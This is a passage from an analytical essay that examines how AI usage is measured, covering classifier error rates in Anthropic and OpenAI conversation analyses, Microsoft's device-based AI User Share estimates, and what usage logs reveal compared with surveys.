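Here that gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, the true share. However, the correction depends on accurate error rates. A test set of 150 conversations would contain about 135 outside the category, and if 7 of those were false alarms, the estimated specificity would be about 95%. With so small a sample, the real figure could be anywhere from about 90% to 97.5%. Putting those two values into the formula gives corrected shares of 4.4% and 12.6%. The sensitivity estimate would be even less certain because it would rest on only 15 conversations.

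With these error rates, the classifier overstates any category with a true share below one third and understates any above it. It also makes changes look smaller. If the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, the measured share would rise from 13.5% to 22%, an increase of 63% instead of 100%. The direction would still be right, so a large change in a published share is usually more trustworthy than its level, provided the classifier and the definitions stay the same.

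Classifier errors could substantially change OpenAI's figure for emotional use. Chatterji and colleagues report that 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, and they contrast this with an earlier claim that therapy and companionship are the leading use of generative AI. If their classifier caught 90% of such messages and wrongly added 1% of all others, the true share would be about 1.0%. If it caught half of them and wrongly added 0.1% of the others, the true share would be about 3.6%. Emotional use would not be the leading use in either case, so their main point would still hold. But people sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so these shares would be about 26 million and 95 million messages a day, and that difference would matter to anyone planning mental health services.

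### Five conversations in 250,000

False alarms matter most for rare categories, which include most forms of misuse. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 14, 2026), Anthropic ran Anthropic Insights on 250,000 conversations from a recent week. The table shows the published shares, the number of conversations each represents if all are shares of the full sample, and the number of false alarms a classifier would add if it wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand.

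| Category | Published share | Conversations | False alarms at one in 1,000 | False alarms compared with published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | about 240 | under 2% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | about 250 | 20% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 | about 250 | 10 times |
| Requests that break election rules | 0.002% | 5 | about 250 | 50 times |

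Even a classifier with 99.9% specificity, which is excellent for most purposes, would wrongly flag about 250 conversations as rule-breaking requests, producing a published share of about 0.1%. Anthropic published 0.002%, so its final count must have wrongly included no more than about one conversation in 50,000. Staff may have reviewed the conversations that a first classifier flagged, or the definition of rule-breaking may have been very strict.

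Some of the five violations counted may not have been real, and the system may have missed others. The missed ones matter more if the aim is to reassure people. If the system caught one violation in ten, there were about 50 in the sample. Strict definitions and extra review make missed violations more likely, because they discard some real cases along with the false alarms. Even with perfect labels, a count of five is compatible with a true rate that would average anywhere from about 2 to 12 violations in a sample of this size. Five is also below the minimum of 15 conversations that Handa and colleagues required to report on a task, so the election analysis presumably followed different rules or counted from a different base.

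Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports a test of how Claude responds to 600 prompts, which does not measure how well a classifier detects violations in the logs. To measure what the classifier misses, staff could write a few hundred realistic violations, mix them into the sample and count how many it finds. Checking for false alarms would be even easier, since authorised staff would have only five conversations to read. Reading conversations at random would be much less practical, because someone would need to read about 150,000 ordinary ones without finding a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 50,000.

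The larger election figures are much more reliable. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (December 3, 2026) reports that elections and voting made up more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day, roughly ten times the October share. A steady rate of false alarms would add about the same amount in both periods, so it could not explain the rise.

The choice of denominator also affects how large these numbers seem. In October, requests about whom or what to vote for made up 0.01% of all US conversations, but about 2% of conversations about elections. These shares also combine very different contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where they presumably knew less about the choices.

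### What a category list hides

The definition of a category can change a share more than labelling errors do. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an essay based on Economic Index data, puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, 66th of 189 topics. Anthropic's October figure of 5.75% is more than ten times as high. The two cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The October analysis counted anything that touched on politics, public policy or social issues, including requests for help with government services. It might therefore count a question about appealing a disability benefits decision as political, while the essay might place the same question under another of its 189 topics.

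OpenAI's list of 24 topics has no category for politics, law or personal finance. Questions about voting would mostly be counted under "specific info", along with sports results and film times, so a surge in them would be hard to see. A tenant's questions about eviction would probably go there too, or under "how-to advice". Health shares a category with fitness and beauty, so questions about chest pain are counted with questions about moisturiser. The list started as an internal tool for identifying which of ChatGPT's capabilities people were requesting, and it suits that purpose better than it suits the needs of a health ministry.

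O*NET describes paid work in the United States, so unpaid care, informal trades and jobs that AI creates fit badly or not at all. Anthropic's 2025 mapping prompt required Claude to choose one of the listed tasks for every conversation that passed the screen, so a new kind of work would appear as a slight increase in an old kind. Studies of donated chats have found country-specific uses that a standard list would also miss.

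Screening out conversations unrelated to work also changes the denominator. The hosts of the podcast Justified Posteriors ask why computing tasks are so overrepresented in the 2025 paper, in an episode titled *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*. Much of the reason is who uses Claude, but the screening contributes too. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2% of ChatGPT messages that are about programming with 33% of work-related Claude conversations, an eightfold gap. But the 4.2% is a share of all ChatGPT messages, most of which are unrelated to work. Technical help, which includes programming, makes up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages, so the gap among work-related uses is closer to threefold.

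### Whose job is it?

A task label does not show the user's job or skill. Handa and colleagues note that a request for a basic omelette recipe does not indicate culinary expertise, and even after they screened the conversations, 23% of those left were not for work. By November 2025, when Anthropic's new purpose label covered all of Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use.

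Occupational labels can be misleading about who is using AI. The category "educational instruction and library" grew from 9% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November, which made it the second largest. According to Anthropic, it mostly consists of help with coursework and the preparation of teaching materials. Many of the users in this category are therefore students, and its growth does not necessarily mean that teachers were taking up AI quickly. The healthcare category similarly includes people who want advice about their own health.

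Predicting effects on jobs requires knowing whether professionals or their clients are using the AI. If dietitians write meal plans with Claude, each of them can see more patients. If patients get their meal plans from Claude, they may stop going to dietitians. Both show up as more use of AI for dietitians' tasks. The automation and augmentation labels don't separate them either, because revising a plan with Claude counts as augmentation whether a patient or a dietitian does it.

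OpenAI avoided the problem for the 130,000 users whose jobs it could match from public sources. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in very different occupations used ChatGPT for much the same activities, with "getting information" and "making decisions and solving problems" among the five most common in nearly every occupation. They conclude that ChatGPT is valuable mainly for supporting decisions. That may be right, but O*NET has only 41 activities at this level of detail, and some are so broad that a nurse checking a dose and a salesperson checking a price would both be getting information.

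## How Microsoft estimates national adoption from device data

Microsoft records which Windows users open an AI website or app, then scales the result up to a country's population. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and introduces the resulting estimate, AI User Share. The estimate uses no conversations, so it has no errors from labelling them.

Microsoft tracks 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and its own Copilot. Some of the others mainly serve one country, such as Alice and GigaChat in Russia, CLOVA X in South Korea and ERNIE Bot in China. Microsoft observes their use mainly on Windows desktops and tablets, which limits the estimate. Someone who uses ChatGPT on a MacBook and an iPhone is counted only through the scaling.

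Misra and colleagues summarise the calculation as a product of three terms:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

Each term is hard to measure directly, and the result depends a lot on the details of how it is estimated. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, 30% of the Windows users Microsoft can observe use AI.

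### Who counts as a user

That 30% leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of usage in a month, but critics and defenders of the method read "usage" differently. AIport, a newsletter that published a long critique of the method, takes it to mean time on the tracked AI services, and objects that the rule ignores casual and exploratory use. Our World in Data takes it to mean any activity that Microsoft can see, so that after 90 minutes of it, a single visit to an AI tool is enough to count someone as a user.

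The paper refers to usage of "the product" without saying which product, but its reasoning supports Our World in Data's interpretation. Misra and colleagues wanted to remove people who are rarely online, or who do most of their browsing on another device, because such people could "skew our AI usage numbers downward". A minimum of 90 minutes on AI tools would itself lower the numbers by excluding light AI users.

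Microsoft's metric counts a person who opened ChatGPT once the same as one who works in it all day. MediaPost described the metric as the number of people who use AI daily, but it doesn't measure daily use. Microsoft is sometimes careless about this distinction too. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that "intensity of use" rose in the leading economies, but the evidence it gives is that in 26 economies more than 30% of working-age people now use AI, which measures how many people use AI rather than how much they use it.

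The filter raises the estimate. Suppose Microsoft observes 1,000 Windows users, of whom 800 pass the filter. Of those 800, 240 use AI, compared with only 10 of the other 200. The share of users who use AI is then 30% with the filter and 25% without it. The 30% figure is better if the 200 use AI on another device. If they just spend little time online, 30% is too high, because the later steps apply it to everyone with a computer.

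### Countries where few people share their data

Windows users can decline to send Microsoft diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Misra and colleagues handle this by mixing a country's own figure with the world average. Write γ for the country's raw share and γ̄ for the global average share, α for the proportion of its users who send data and ᾱ for the global average of that proportion. If α is below ᾱ,

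blended share = γ · (α / ᾱ) + γ̄ · (1 − α / ᾱ).

Countries at or above the average opt-in rate keep their raw share. For countries below the average, the estimate is a weighted average of the raw share and the global AI share. For example, if a country has a raw share of 30% and half the average opt-in rate, and the global share is 15%, each share gets half the weight and the estimate is 22.5%.

AIport argues that this flattens regional differences and undercounts adoption. It does flatten the differences, but it undercounts adoption only in countries above the world average. A country with a raw share of 5% and the same opt-in rate would be adjusted up to 10%. The European countries with many opt-outs are probably mostly above the average, so Microsoft probably understates AI use there. France, Ireland and Norway still rank in the world's top five, and their true figures could be higher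 if Microsoft blended theirs.

Blending a country's figure with the world average is a sensible way to handle a small, noisy sample, but it doesn't address a low opt-in rate. A large country where only one user in five shares diagnostic data may still send Microsoft records from millions of computers, so its figure contains very little random noise. But people who switch off diagnostic data may use AI more or less than people who leave it on, and the world average contains no information about that difference. An average of similar neighbouring countries would at least be a better guess.

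### From Windows computers to the whole population

To extend the result beyond Windows, Misra and colleagues estimate how many PCs and tablets a country has. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market, as estimated by the web analytics company StatCounter, and then by the working-age population. The result can exceed one device per person, so they rescale it:

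device factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

Suppose the worst-equipped country has 0.05 devices per working-age person, the country at the 90th percentile has 1.05, and the invented country has 0.83. Its factor is then about 0.8. Multiplying 22.5% by 0.8 gives a desktop AI share of 18%.

This term is labeled in the paper's formula as the percentage of the population with a desktop device, but it is a country's position on a scale between the worst- and best-equipped countries. It tends to overstate that percentage at both ends of the scale. The constant of 0.1 makes the country with 5 devices per 100 people count as if 10 people in 100 had one, which doubles its estimate. The country at the 90th percentile counts as if everybody had a computer, even if many people there have two and others none. A country's position can also change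 when device ownership there has not, because the scale depends on ownership in other countries.

To estimate AI use on phones, Misra and colleagues take StatCounter's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country and assume that AI use splits the same way. If the invented country has equal mobile and desktop traffic, its estimated mobile AI share is also 18%. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, they use the regional average instead.

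This step matters most in countries where people mainly go online by phone, and its errors can go in either direction. Replacing a very high ratio with a regional one lowers the estimate for the countries that depend most on phones. But computer owners in these countries are probably richer and more likely to have office jobs than people who only have a phone, so assuming that phone users have the same AI habits probably raises the estimate. Traffic is also a poor measure of the number of people, since someone who scrolls for six hours a day adds a lot of mobile traffic but is still one person. Misra and colleagues concede that their assumptions here are difficult to validate, and I don't see how anyone could tell from the published material whether the net error makes the estimate for a given phone-first country too high or too low.

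The last step corrects for people who use AI on both a computer and a phone. If *d* is the desktop share and *m* the mobile share, Misra and colleagues calculate

AI User Share = *d* + *m* − *d* · *m*.

This assumes that someone who uses AI on a computer is just as likely as anyone else to use it on a phone. In the invented country, that gives 18% + 18% − 3.2%, or about 32.8%. If the phone users and the computer users are all the same people, the answer is 18%.

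The true share is somewhere between the two estimates, and probably well below the higher one. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is likely larger than they assume, but describe the possible overestimate as slight. If half of the invented country's desktop AI users also used AI on their phones, however, its share would be 27%, almost six points lower than the estimate that assumes independence. That assumption causes less error in countries where people mainly use phones. With 4% on desktop and 12% on mobile, independence gives 15.5% and complete overlap gives 12%.

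### China, Russia, Iran and the countries without their own estimate

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts AI use in China at 16.3% for the second half of 2025. According to AIport, official Chinese statistics for 2025 put it at about 36.5% of the population. The list of 19 tools explains at least some of the gap. It includes DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, but not Yuanbao, an assistant inside the messaging app WeChat, or ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Doubao reportedly has more than 100 million daily users, about a tenth of the working-age population implied by Misra and colleagues' estimates. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because the official one may count kinds of use that Microsoft deliberately leaves out, but Microsoft's very probably understates how many Chinese people use AI.

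The same omission lowers the figures elsewhere. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which has a more accurate title than most presentations of this data, notes that the measure excludes AI features built into other software. As more people use AI in their search engine or word processor, counts of chatbot visits will miss more AI use.

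In Russia, the parliamentary deputy Anton Gorelkin objected that Microsoft had too little data to draw conclusions because it had withdrawn from the market. The direction of the error is less clear than in China. Microsoft tracks Russian assistants such as Alice and GigaChat but misses the AI built into Yandex's browser, which makes its estimate of 8.0% lower than it would otherwise be. If few Russian users share data, blending would raise the estimate towards the world average. In Iran, many people reach foreign AI services through VPNs, which make their traffic appear to come from another country. AIport argues that this moves Iranian use into other countries' totals.

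Microsoft urges caution about data from Iran and Russia, but it included them in its list of the 15 economies where AI adoption has grown fastest since June 2025 (Iran up 31.4%, Russia up 24.6%).

Another 36 of the 147 economies have no estimate of their own. Misra and colleagues group countries with too little traffic or fewer than 2 million people into regions, and give each country its region's average. Nigeria therefore has the same figure as Niger, Mali and nine other West African countries: 8.7% in the first half of 2025 and 9.3% in the second. A Nigerian minister could learn almost nothing from that rise about whether a national AI training scheme was working.

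Using these averages for anything else gives strange results. The paper's country table also shows AI users as a share of people with internet access. Uganda ranks first in the world on this measure at 66%, ahead of Singapore at 61%, because the paper divides an East African average by Uganda's own very low rate of internet access.

### What the estimates show

In the first paper's estimates, about 15% of the world's working-age people used AI, with the United Arab Emirates and Singapore far ahead at 59% each. The table shows how some estimates have changed since. Its figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, except the Emirates figure. IT之家 repeated the previous quarter's number for the Emirates, so that figure comes from a September report on the Thai news service RYT9 (2026).

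| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
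| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |

Microsoft's late-2025 figure is roughly one in six people aged 15 to 64, which is a good deal fewer people than the "roughly one in six people worldwide" in Microsoft's summary. The age range applies only to the denominator. The published method describes no step that removes usage by people outside that range, such as a 70-year-old's visits to ChatGPT.

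The gap in AI use between the Global North and South, which Microsoft has repeatedly stressed, grew from 9.8 percentage points to 12.6. But use grew at almost the same rate in both over that period, by about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Scaling by the device factor also helps to widen the gap in points. If the share of Windows users who use AI rises by four points in two countries, the desktop estimate rises by four points where the device factor is 1 and by less than one point where it is 0.2.

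A similar problem affects the finding that AI use follows national income. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per person. Some relationship surely exists, but the method creates part of the correlation, because poor countries have fewer computers and so get a lower device factor. A correlation using only the raw share of Windows users who use AI would be a fairer test.

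Misra and colleagues also found that in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, among those with their own estimates, AI users made up an average of 23% of people online, against 20% in the other countries. They conclude that the main barrier is access, not lack of demand. They may well be right, but where few people are online, those few are likely to be unusually well educated and well off, so their AI use is weak evidence about what everyone else would do with a connection.

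### How much of the movement is real

The world figure rose by 1.5 points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Neither the original paper nor Microsoft's reports on those two periods give an error range, so readers can't compare the rise with its uncertainty. Random sampling error is probably tiny because so many computers run Windows. The assumptions are a larger source of uncertainty, but an error that stays the same from one report to the next affects the level much more than the trend.

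Small changes in the inputs could produce a rise of this size, though. If the invented country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic went from 1.0 to 1.1, its AI User Share would go up by 1.5 points even if its Windows users' behavior stayed the same. If its opt-in rate went from 50% to 60% of the average, its share would rise by about two points. The paper's country table gives the final shares without the opt-in rates or scaling factors, so an outsider can't separate these effects from real growth.

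The pattern across countries suggests that AI use is very likely growing, even if the figure of 1.5 points is not exact. Adoption fell in only two of the 147 economies in the second half of 2025, Jamaica and Ukraine, each by 0.1 points. Random noise would have produced many more falls. A change of method that affected every country could explain a general rise, but it would not easily explain why South Korea gained 6.4 points in the following period while Israel gained 2.0. Microsoft also reports that South Korea has become ChatGPT's second-largest market for subscribers, which is consistent with the steep rise there. The data also clearly reflects large events. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, China's share rose from 8% to 20% on a three-month average, while the US share stayed at around 25%.

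The speed of that growth is much harder to judge, partly because it is unclear which months some figures cover. Misra and colleagues pooled data going back to late 2024, but Microsoft's later reports present the same numbers as figures for the first half of 2025. Including the earlier months lowers the starting point and so exaggerates the later rise. China's figures are especially puzzling because its three-month average had already reached 20% in the first paper, yet Microsoft reported 16.3% for the second half of 2025. Either China lost nearly a fifth of its AI users, or the later figure also averages in older data.

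Microsoft's sources also give different periods for the 16.3% world figure. Its January report dates the figure to the second half of 2025, but a Swiss press release from Microsoft (2026) dates it to the fourth quarter. If it is a fourth-quarter figure, growth slowed from 1.5 percentage points in one quarter to 1.0 in the next. If it is a half-year average, its midpoint is four and a half months before the midpoint of the first quarter of 2026, and growth was steady at about a third of a percentage point per month.

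National rankings are even less reliable. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that the United States had "finally started to move up", from 24th to 21st. It had passed Denmark, Germany and Poland, which it had trailed by 0.2 to 0.4 points and now led by 0.1 to 0.3. These differences are far too small for the method to detect reliably, particularly if Microsoft blends any of those three countries' figures with the world average, as it does for some European countries. In the next quarter, the United States' share rose by 1.7 points, more than the world's, but the country stayed in 21st place and MediaPost reported in its headline that it had stalled.

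## What the logs show that surveys and official statistics do not

Conversation logs record what people did with AI and when, including details that people forget or would never think to mention. This makes them a better argument for usage telemetry than national adoption figures like Microsoft's, since a household survey could also estimate what share of a country uses AI, and would provide a margin of error.

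### The tax deadline and other rhythms

The eightfold rise in tax questions on Claude just before the US filing deadline is probably the clearest example of what the logs add to surveys and official statistics. Anthropic found that the share of tax questions stayed about as high on the deadline, April 15, 2026, and dropped sharply on April 16. Anthropic doesn't set the deadline, so the spike is also a check on its data pipeline. If the pipeline misdated or mislabelled many conversations, the peak would be blurred or missing.

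The test covers only part of what the instrument has to do, though. Tax questions have a distinctive vocabulary, and a classifier that recognises them easily may still do badly on vaguer topics, such as emotional support. The classifier could also overcount or undercount tax questions by the same factor every day and still show a sharp peak. And the peak is compared with an average day in May, just after the filing season, which is a low baseline. A comparison with early March would presumably have shown a smaller increase.

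Daily sampling also shows smaller patterns by hour and day of the week. People ask for the news most often at 7 a.m. local time and for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask less about slide decks and more about medical questions and investments. Conversations about starting a business peak at weekends, while those about job applications fall. The work people do at night and at weekends leans towards the tasks of better-paid occupations, even when Anthropic excludes computing jobs.

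A poll would have shown the April 16 fall in Americans' use of chatbots for taxes only if it ran every day and somebody had thought of the question in advance. A poll taken in mid-April could have been published within days, though, while Anthropic took about ten weeks to publish its data. Hourly patterns are even harder to get from surveys. The American Time Use Survey records everything respondents did on one day, but its standard activity codes don't show whether they used AI. Its results are also published about six months after the year ends, so those for April 2026 will appear in mid-2027.

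### What people take away, and how much they hand over

In the June 2026 report, Claude's classifier found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Work conversations most often produced documents, while personal ones mostly produced explanations and recommendations. Most questionnaires don't collect this much detail. A survey that asked people whether they use AI "for writing" would group fan fiction writers with advertising copywriters. In the logs, more than 80% of conversations that produced creative writing were personal, while 80% of those that produced marketing content were for work.

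Data on outputs also lets researchers compare how people work in different products. On the five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. Some of that gap exists because people make different things with a coding agent, but Anthropic attributes about two thirds of it to people delegating more when they produce the same kind of output. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 output types, including non-coding outputs such as blog posts. For scripts and snippets of code, the difference was 0.53 points.

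One possible explanation is that Claude Code more often runs on better models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line of models at the time, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, and Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That comparison doesn't account for differences between users. Someone who opens a coding agent to write a blog post may delegate everything, and might do the same in a chat window.

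Few people could say how much freedom they gave an AI system across a month of sessions, so a survey would not have found a difference of this size. A laboratory study could do better than a survey or the logs by giving the same people the same task on both surfaces, but it would take months and cover only a handful of tasks.

Logs can also show changes within one kind of work. Official statistics don't record how programmers divide their time, but in an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half.

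### What people ask for

In the 2025 paper on consumer use, Chatterji and colleagues tracked how the mix of topics changed over a year.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

These are shares of a total that grew more than fivefold over the same period. Writing's share fell by a third, but the number of writing messages more than tripled, and the number of technical help messages roughly doubled. Technical help's share may also have fallen because programmers moved to coding agents and the API, which this sample leaves out. Multimedia's share jumped in April 2025, just after ChatGPT gained new image-making features, which is another sign that the labels track real events.

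Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all ChatGPT messages. About two thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. Classified by intent, 49% of all messages were Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work messages, 56% were Doing and 35% Asking, and nearly three quarters of the Doing messages were about writing.

The earlier claim that therapy and companionship are the leading use came from a ranking of examples gathered by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People are much more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email, so a ranking built from posts will exaggerate personal uses. The 1.9% share for relationships and personal reflection in OpenAI's logs corrects that claim, although it measures how many messages concern these topics, not how much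 they matter to users. Someone who sends 50 messages a week about spreadsheets and one about his marriage adds almost nothing to the 1.9%, but he might say in a survey that the one about his marriage mattered most.

I think the biggest advantage that logs have over surveys is that they can be used to answer new questions about the past, for as long as companies keep the records. Chatterji and colleagues applied classifiers from 2025 to messages that people had sent in May 2024, so they could ask a new question about the previous year and get an answer on the same definitions. If a new concern emerges in 2027, a company that still has the logs can check whether it was already growing in 2026, while a statistics office that hadn't asked about it would have no earlier data. A survey of current ChatGPT use would give the share of people who do each thing, which OpenAI's message shares do not.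 It would probably take about as long as the paper, which appeared less than three months after the last messages in its main sample.

 

### Survey answers joined to usage

Logs do not record what users hope for or fear, and survey researchers usually have only a rough idea of how respondents use AI. For its June report, Anthropic combined survey answers with usage logs. It invited a random sample of Claude users to take a survey, then sampled up to 20 of each respondent's sessions from mid-May to early June 2026. After excluding people with fewer than five sessions, it had about 9,700 respondents, roughly 30% of them in computing jobs.

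Anthropic compared the share of each person's sessions that counted as automation with their survey answers. People with a higher share expected AI to take on more of their tasks within a year. They were also more optimistic about its effect on all six aspects of work covered: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The differences were largest for pay and finding a job. They were more likely than others to say AI was making their skills more valuable, and about as likely to say they were learning more.

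These results run against the common worry that people who hand their work to AI have the most to fear from it. But Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegation and the optimism. To check, it adjusted for how long each person had used Claude.ai, on the theory that early adopters are keener, and the estimates barely changed. That is a fairly weak check, since an early adopter may have soured on AI and a newcomer may be thrilled with it. No adjustment can correct for people missing from the sample of 9,700, such as a translator who lost her clients to AI and cancelled her subscription.

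Respondents were also less optimistic about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, but more than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs.

If an ordinary survey asked people both how much they delegate and how they feel about the future, cheerful respondents might exaggerate on both questions and create a correlation between them. Measuring delegation from the logs avoids this. The log measure adds some noise, because the automation share for someone with five sessions can only move in steps of 20 points, but noise of this kind usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

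The linked results appeared within about a month of the last sessions. Anthropic also surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and published the results on May 27. Those results took longer to appear, but the survey included people who don't use coding agents, so it could show that twice as many researchers with typically male names used coding agents as researchers with typically female names. The linked survey could only compare women and men who already used Claude. Among those users, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for occupation.

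### Inside organisations

Consumer logs rarely show where a user works. Logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to large organisations, come with more context because the employer sets up the accounts and often supplies job titles. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses four samples and links these records to industries, categorised messages and company accounts.

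| Sample | Contents | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Usage panel | Weekly usage of organisations that adopted between January 2024 and March 2026 | How fast is use growing? |
| Job titles | 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, six months after adoption | Who uses it, and how heavily? |
| Tasks | 973 of those organisations and 8.7 million messages, in 60 categories | What do they use it for? |
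| Company accounts | 417 US public companies with matched usage, and 11,784 without an Enterprise account | Which companies adopt it? |

ChatGPT Enterprise's text output, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so they account for about half of the increase. Growth sped up in early 2026 for old and new customers at the same time. If organisations were learning gradually, those that started earlier should have sped up earlier, so the cause was probably something that reached all of them at once. A better model could explain this, as could a model that writes longer answers, which would raise the token count even if staff sent no more messages.

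Adopters were much larger than other public companies, with median revenue of about $2.3 billion against $210 million and a median workforce of 2,934 against 424. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year. Among adopters, though, larger companies used ChatGPT less per employee. Companies that had previously invested more per employee in research and development were also more likely to adopt. These are associations, and some of the "non-adopters" may be heavy users of Claude or Gemini.

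ChatGPT use was spread across many roles within organisations. At the average employer, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly active users, executives 10%, and early-career workers and trainees 7%. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11%, and finance and marketing about 5% each. Many users had missing or unclear job titles. OpenAI also doesn't know how many people each employer has in each role, so it can't tell from the 7% whether early-career workers and trainees are more or less likely than other staff to use ChatGPT.

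Early-career workers who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. Analysts and marketing staff also sent more than average. Chatterji and colleagues warn against treating message counts as a measure of economic importance. A junior employee may get less from 20 short requests than a director gets from one.

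In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half asked for help with technical digital work. The tasks that people tried at least once varied by industry. Tax and financial work, for example, was much more common in finance and insurance. The tasks that accounted for most messages varied less, because writing, technical work and communication dominated in every industry.

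A survey of companies could have shown sooner which ones adopt AI. The enterprise data ended in March and the paper is dated August 13, whereas the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and includes small private ones. Researchers can also use surveys to ask companies why they have not adopted AI. The finding about junior staff would be much harder to get from a survey, because many employees at each of hundreds of companies would have to remember accurately how many messages they sent.

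### How scientists divide their sessions

A usage share is more informative when compared with another measure. In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published on November 5, economists compared the share of research sessions devoted to each activity with the share of working time that researchers spend on it. The sessions ran from August 2 to September 30. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), 128,914 of them came from chat and Cowork and 78,135 from Claude Code. The shares below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

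| Activity | Chat and Cowork sessions | Claude Code sessions | Estimated working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

Relative to the time scientists spend on each task, they used Claude Code about 1.7 times as much as expected for data analysis and less than half as much as expected for data gathering. Yet the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked data gathering second only to ideas in importance to research results. Anthropic's main explanation is that people use AI where it already works well. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's capability ratings took up about twice their expected share of use in chat and Cowork, and about four times their expected share in Claude Code. Gathering data often involves physical work, which a chatbot can't do.

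The comparison is informative, but it sets shares of sessions against shares of working time, and sessions vary in length. An analysis session in Claude Code may run all afternoon, while a useful conversation about a hypothesis may take ten minutes. Ideas also come up in sessions that the classifier files under another activity. The result for ideas also depends on the product. Ideas made up 8% of a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, slightly more than their share of working time.

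A day later, OpenAI published a study that found a different leading use. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Both studies could be right. OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted sessions, so writing carries more weight in OpenAI's figures if it takes more messages per session. The two products may also attract different scientists, or the same scientists may use each for different work.

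Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request required more expertise. Scientists could have reported in a survey which activities they use AI for, but probably not how often they follow up on an answer. The working-time and importance figures have to come from outside the logs. Anthropic published its results five weeks after the last session in its data, which is quick even compared with opinion polls that use academic samples.

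### Distress and emotional reliance

By June 2025, 73% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, and some of the uses that matter most to public health are a tiny part of that. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

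These small percentages represent many people. Even at the 700 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in July 2025, 0.07% is 490,000 people and 0.15% is 1.05 million. The groups may overlap, so the two numbers can't simply be added. Both are also weekly figures, so the total over a year is far higher if different people are in crisis each week. If the same people return every week, the total is not much higher, but their situation may be worse.

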